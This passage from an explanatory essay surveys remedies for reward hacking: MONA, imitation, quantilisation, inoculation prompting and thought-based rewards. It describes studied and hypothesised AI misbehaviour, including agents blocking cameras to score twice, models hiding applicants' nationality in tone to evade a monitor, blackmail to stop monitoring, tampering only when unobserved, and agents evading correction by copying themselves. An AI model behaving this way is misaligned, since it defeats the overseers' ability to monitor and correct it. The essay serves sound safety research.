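The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 on every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can score twice. Supposing that the honest route takes 10 steps and the hack takes 30, the honest route earns 0.9 and the hack earns 1.7. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took these figures from the data that Farquhar's team released, and added an overseer that had to learn what to approve of:

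| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row provides little evidence about safety. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and it mostly failed to do anything. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole won't get two in. The row does show that nobody has yet demonstrated the 99.9% figure with the kind of overseer a real project would have.

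### What the overseer may look at

MONA depends on an overseer who judges whether a step looks like a good idea, not how it turned out. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan application and used the result as the approval score, the model again hid applicants' nationalities in its summaries, because the summaries' tone swayed the frozen copy too. At the extreme, rewarding each step according to the final outcome is ordinary reinforcement learning.

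Prediction can also introduce the problem. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to estimate how well each summary will turn out. Traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score without mentioning that the score would come from cheating.

MONA also keeps the agent from ever learning a good plan that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on existing systems, preferring better monitoring, and proposed it for much more capable ones. The loss would be greatest in those more capable systems, because they would have the most plans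 that people can't follow.

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. MONA also rewards the cleaning robot for covering its camera if the robot keeps a lens cap on its arm and the reward rises as soon as the picture goes black. The agent also has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current step. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that this could be a severe constraint for a system that can do a lot of damage in one step.

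### Four ways to optimise less, or differently

Other remedies give up on maximising a reward signal altogether, or hold the maximising back:

| Remedy | Route it closes | Cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation: copy what a demonstrator does | There is no reward signal to raise | Little guidance on doing better than the demonstrator | The agent can't corrupt the demonstrations or influence the demonstrator |
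| Quantilisation: choose at random among the better plans that people might choose | Extreme plans that people almost never choose | Gives up the best plans | Tampering is very rare among people's plans |
| Risk aversion: judge each plan by a pessimistic hypothesis | Tampering that pays only if an optimistic hypothesis is true | Refuses good plans that are unfamiliar | The agent still believes that tampering might be worthless |
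| Inverse reinforcement learning: infer what people want from what they do | Treating the reward number as the goal | Needs a good model of people and good estimates of its own uncertainty | People act roughly in line with what they want, and the agent sees what they really did |

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that an advanced agent would intervene in the provision of its reward, but they think the first three approaches may avoid the problem. Their argument requires an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected reward, and none of the three does this. Each approach still has a weakness.

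How well imitation works depends on how the demonstrations reach the agent. In REALab, imitators did well when the demonstrations came through a secure channel, tampering in 8% of episodes and earning a return of 14.0. They did much worse when the blocks carried the demonstrations, which Uesato and colleagues attribute largely to the design of the blocks. They add that plain imitation treats all mistakes alike, so an agent may put as much effort into copying trivial actions as important ones.

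Quantilisation limits the chance of tampering on each choice. Suppose a careful cleaner would choose a tampering plan once in a million times, and the robot picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of the cleaner's possible plans. Even if every tampering plan is in that 1%, the robot has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of tampering each time it chooses. But a single success may be all it needs, and over 10,000 such choices it has up to a 63% chance of tampering at least once.

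A risk-averse robot can consider both hypotheses from Cohen's camera example, that reward tracks the world or that it tracks the message. Holding a piece of paper in front of the camera is worth 1 if reward tracks the message and 0 if it tracks the world, while honest work is worth 0.6 either way. A robot that judges plans by their worst case therefore does the honest work until something covers the camera by accident. The reward that follows contradicts the world hypothesis, leaving only the message hypothesis, under which holding up the paper is worth more than honest work.

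Cohen and his co-authors are more critical of inverse reinforcement learning. They argue that approximate solutions to assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it has to infer, can fail in a similar way. The machine observes people's actions only through a record, so it may come to treat the record as its objective and take control of it. The usual reply is that an agent unsure of what people want has a reason to keep its sources reliable. That seems right while the agent is still unsure whether the record itself is what matters. If it became confident that it is, it would try to stop people from interfering with the record.

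### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Developers of language models still mostly use ordinary reinforcement learning and patch flaws as they find them. Some flaws get through, so another kind of remedy is to accept that the model will learn to cheat in training and try to limit what else it learns from cheating.

Inoculation prompting adds a sentence to the training prompt saying that the shortcut is acceptable there. Developers leave the sentence out when they deploy the model. The reasoning is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions practises both cheating and defying the people it works for. If the prompt permits the shortcut, the model can take it and still be obedient.

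With the extra sentence, the models in MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 experiment still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), adding the sentence was the most reliable remedy in that study, and Anthropic has since written the technique into Claude's constitution.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating, and averaged ten measures of misalignment. One measure tested whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and another whether it would frame a colleague. In five training runs without the extra sentence, the cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With the sentence, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

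An attempt at the British AI Security Institute was less successful. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained a small model with six versions of the prompt and found no clear benefit. On the two tests that produced most of the misalignment, the highest rates came from prompts that allowed cheating. But later runs suggested that the training setting they used produces less misalignment anyway, so there was little for the method to prevent.

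### The permission can become a trigger

A model that learns to misbehave when its prompt contains a certain sentence may do so again whenever it sees that sentence or a similar one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal details that happened to match Hitler's, such as a liking for Wagner. When they asked the models their name in the format of the training questions, 31% of the answers were "Hitler". They then trained ten more models with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers without that prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the prompt was restored.

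Prompts with the opposite meaning could also bring the behaviour back. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters did so at substantial rates, though the rates varied a lot between models. The models seem to have learned the wording of the original prompt at least as much as what it permitted.

Most of these experiments trained models on text they hadn't written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues came closer by training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false answers to trivia questions. Given the exact training prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a version trained on another model's answers. It gave none when the prompt was similar or opposite. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data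 also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. None of these tests used reinforcement learning, so the size of the side effect in real training is still unknown.

Good test results are also hard to interpret. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports an objection that a model may behave well in tests partly because the test prompt differs from the training prompt, not because it failed to learn the unwanted trait. To distinguish these explanations, testers have to try many prompts that resemble the training prompt, and they can't try them all.

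One way to avoid a triggering sentence might be to teach the model beforehand that cheating in training is fine. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Every direct measure showed that the model had accepted this view. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after practising cheating, it was more misaligned than the models without any inoculation, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

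They suggest that such documents can create a new association but can't easily break an old one. When they used the same method to link reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, the link held. The association between cheating and villainy presumably comes from the vast amount of text a model is trained on first, and a few hundred million words didn't undo it. They tested only one model with a light form of fine-tuning, so heavier fine-tuning might work. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a related method, which teaches the model an invented word that marks a context as quarantined. There too, every prompt that contained the word raised misalignment, and negating the prompt often failed to stop it.

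Inoculation prompting can keep a shortcut from changing the model's behaviour elsewhere, provided the developers know roughly which shortcuts exist and nothing resembling the permission to cheat appears later. It doesn't block any way of reaching the reward signal, so the model still cheats, and prompts that encourage cheating can make it learn the cheat sooner. Højmark and colleagues also call it a partial remedy for reward-seeking, because it narrows the gap between what developers intend and what the grader rewards.

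### Rewards from the world, adjusted by the user

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, are more hopeful about reward. In their book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead of human text. They point out that many measurable quantities could serve as rewards, such as exam results, energy use, profit and heart rate.

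Silver and Sutton accept that an agent optimizing only one such number wouldn't reliably do what people want. They therefore propose using a neural network as the reward function, which would choose and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. If a user asks for help getting fit, for example, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would retrain the network. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning and correct mistakes as they appear. They present this as one possible approach and expect there may be others.

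Byrnes objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent rewarded for the steps a wearable tracker counts can earn more by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise and stop them from switching the agent off.

Silver and Sutton's proposal addresses the first of these. A user whose tracker is on a paint shaker will soon report that they aren't getting any fitter, and the reward function will adapt. Byrnes agrees that this cycle of training, noticing a problem and fixing it works well today, and expects it to keep producing impressive results for some time. But he thinks it will stop working once an agent can plan around it. Such an agent would treat the correction as an obstacle, and might hide what it was doing until nobody could correct it. Some plans, such as the agent copying itself to another computer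 or editing its reward function, also leave no time for a correction.

In the cleaning robot's terms, the proposal protects against input tampering by adding a second signal, the user's satisfaction, which the agent can then pursue through feedback tampering. Whether this defeats the proposal depends on how capable the agent is and how closely people watch it. Byrnes predicts that agents that learn mostly from experience would by default be indifferent to whether people live or die. He thinks today's language models are different because they take much of their behaviour from human writing, though he sees growing signs of ruthlessness as developers add more reinforcement learning.

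### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's outward behavior and its results. He worries that such a reward doesn't distinguish an agent that won't cheat from one that cheats without getting caught. Suppose the robot gains 2 from tampering when nobody notices and loses 10 when somebody does, and supervisors notice 5% of the time. It then gains 1.4 on average from tampering. Raising the penalty to 40 brings the average down to −0.1, which would deter a robot that can't tell when someone is checking. A robot that can tell still gains 2 every time it tampers unobserved, whatever the penalty. The REALab agent that moved its blocks a little at a time had learned something similar.

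Human rewards seem to work differently. Someone who thinks about cheating a friend may feel bad at the thought, even if the friend would never find out. Byrnes argues that more than 95% of people have innate social drives that make kindness and following norms rewarding in themselves, and that something in the brain's reward system must produce these drives. He suggests building a reward function that also responds to what the agent is thinking. The cleaning robot would then lose reward for thinking about capping the lens, whether or not anyone saw the cap.

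If it worked, this would prevent undetected tampering, which remains possible with every outward reward. But so far it is only a direction for research. Byrnes writes that nobody knows how this part of the human reward system works. He has studied the question for years and says he has no good plan yet and believes nobody else does either.

The designers would also need to read the agent's thoughts correctly, and keep doing so as it learns, a difficulty that belief-based rewards share. They would have to decide which thoughts to punish, since a robot whose job includes protecting its camera has to think about lens caps. And once thoughts affect the reward, training can shape them to satisfy the system that reads them. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, the loan model conveyed the nationality through its tone instead of stating it, and the monitor didn't detect it. Training might likewise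 remove the pattern of activity that reveals an agent's plan while leaving the plan intact.
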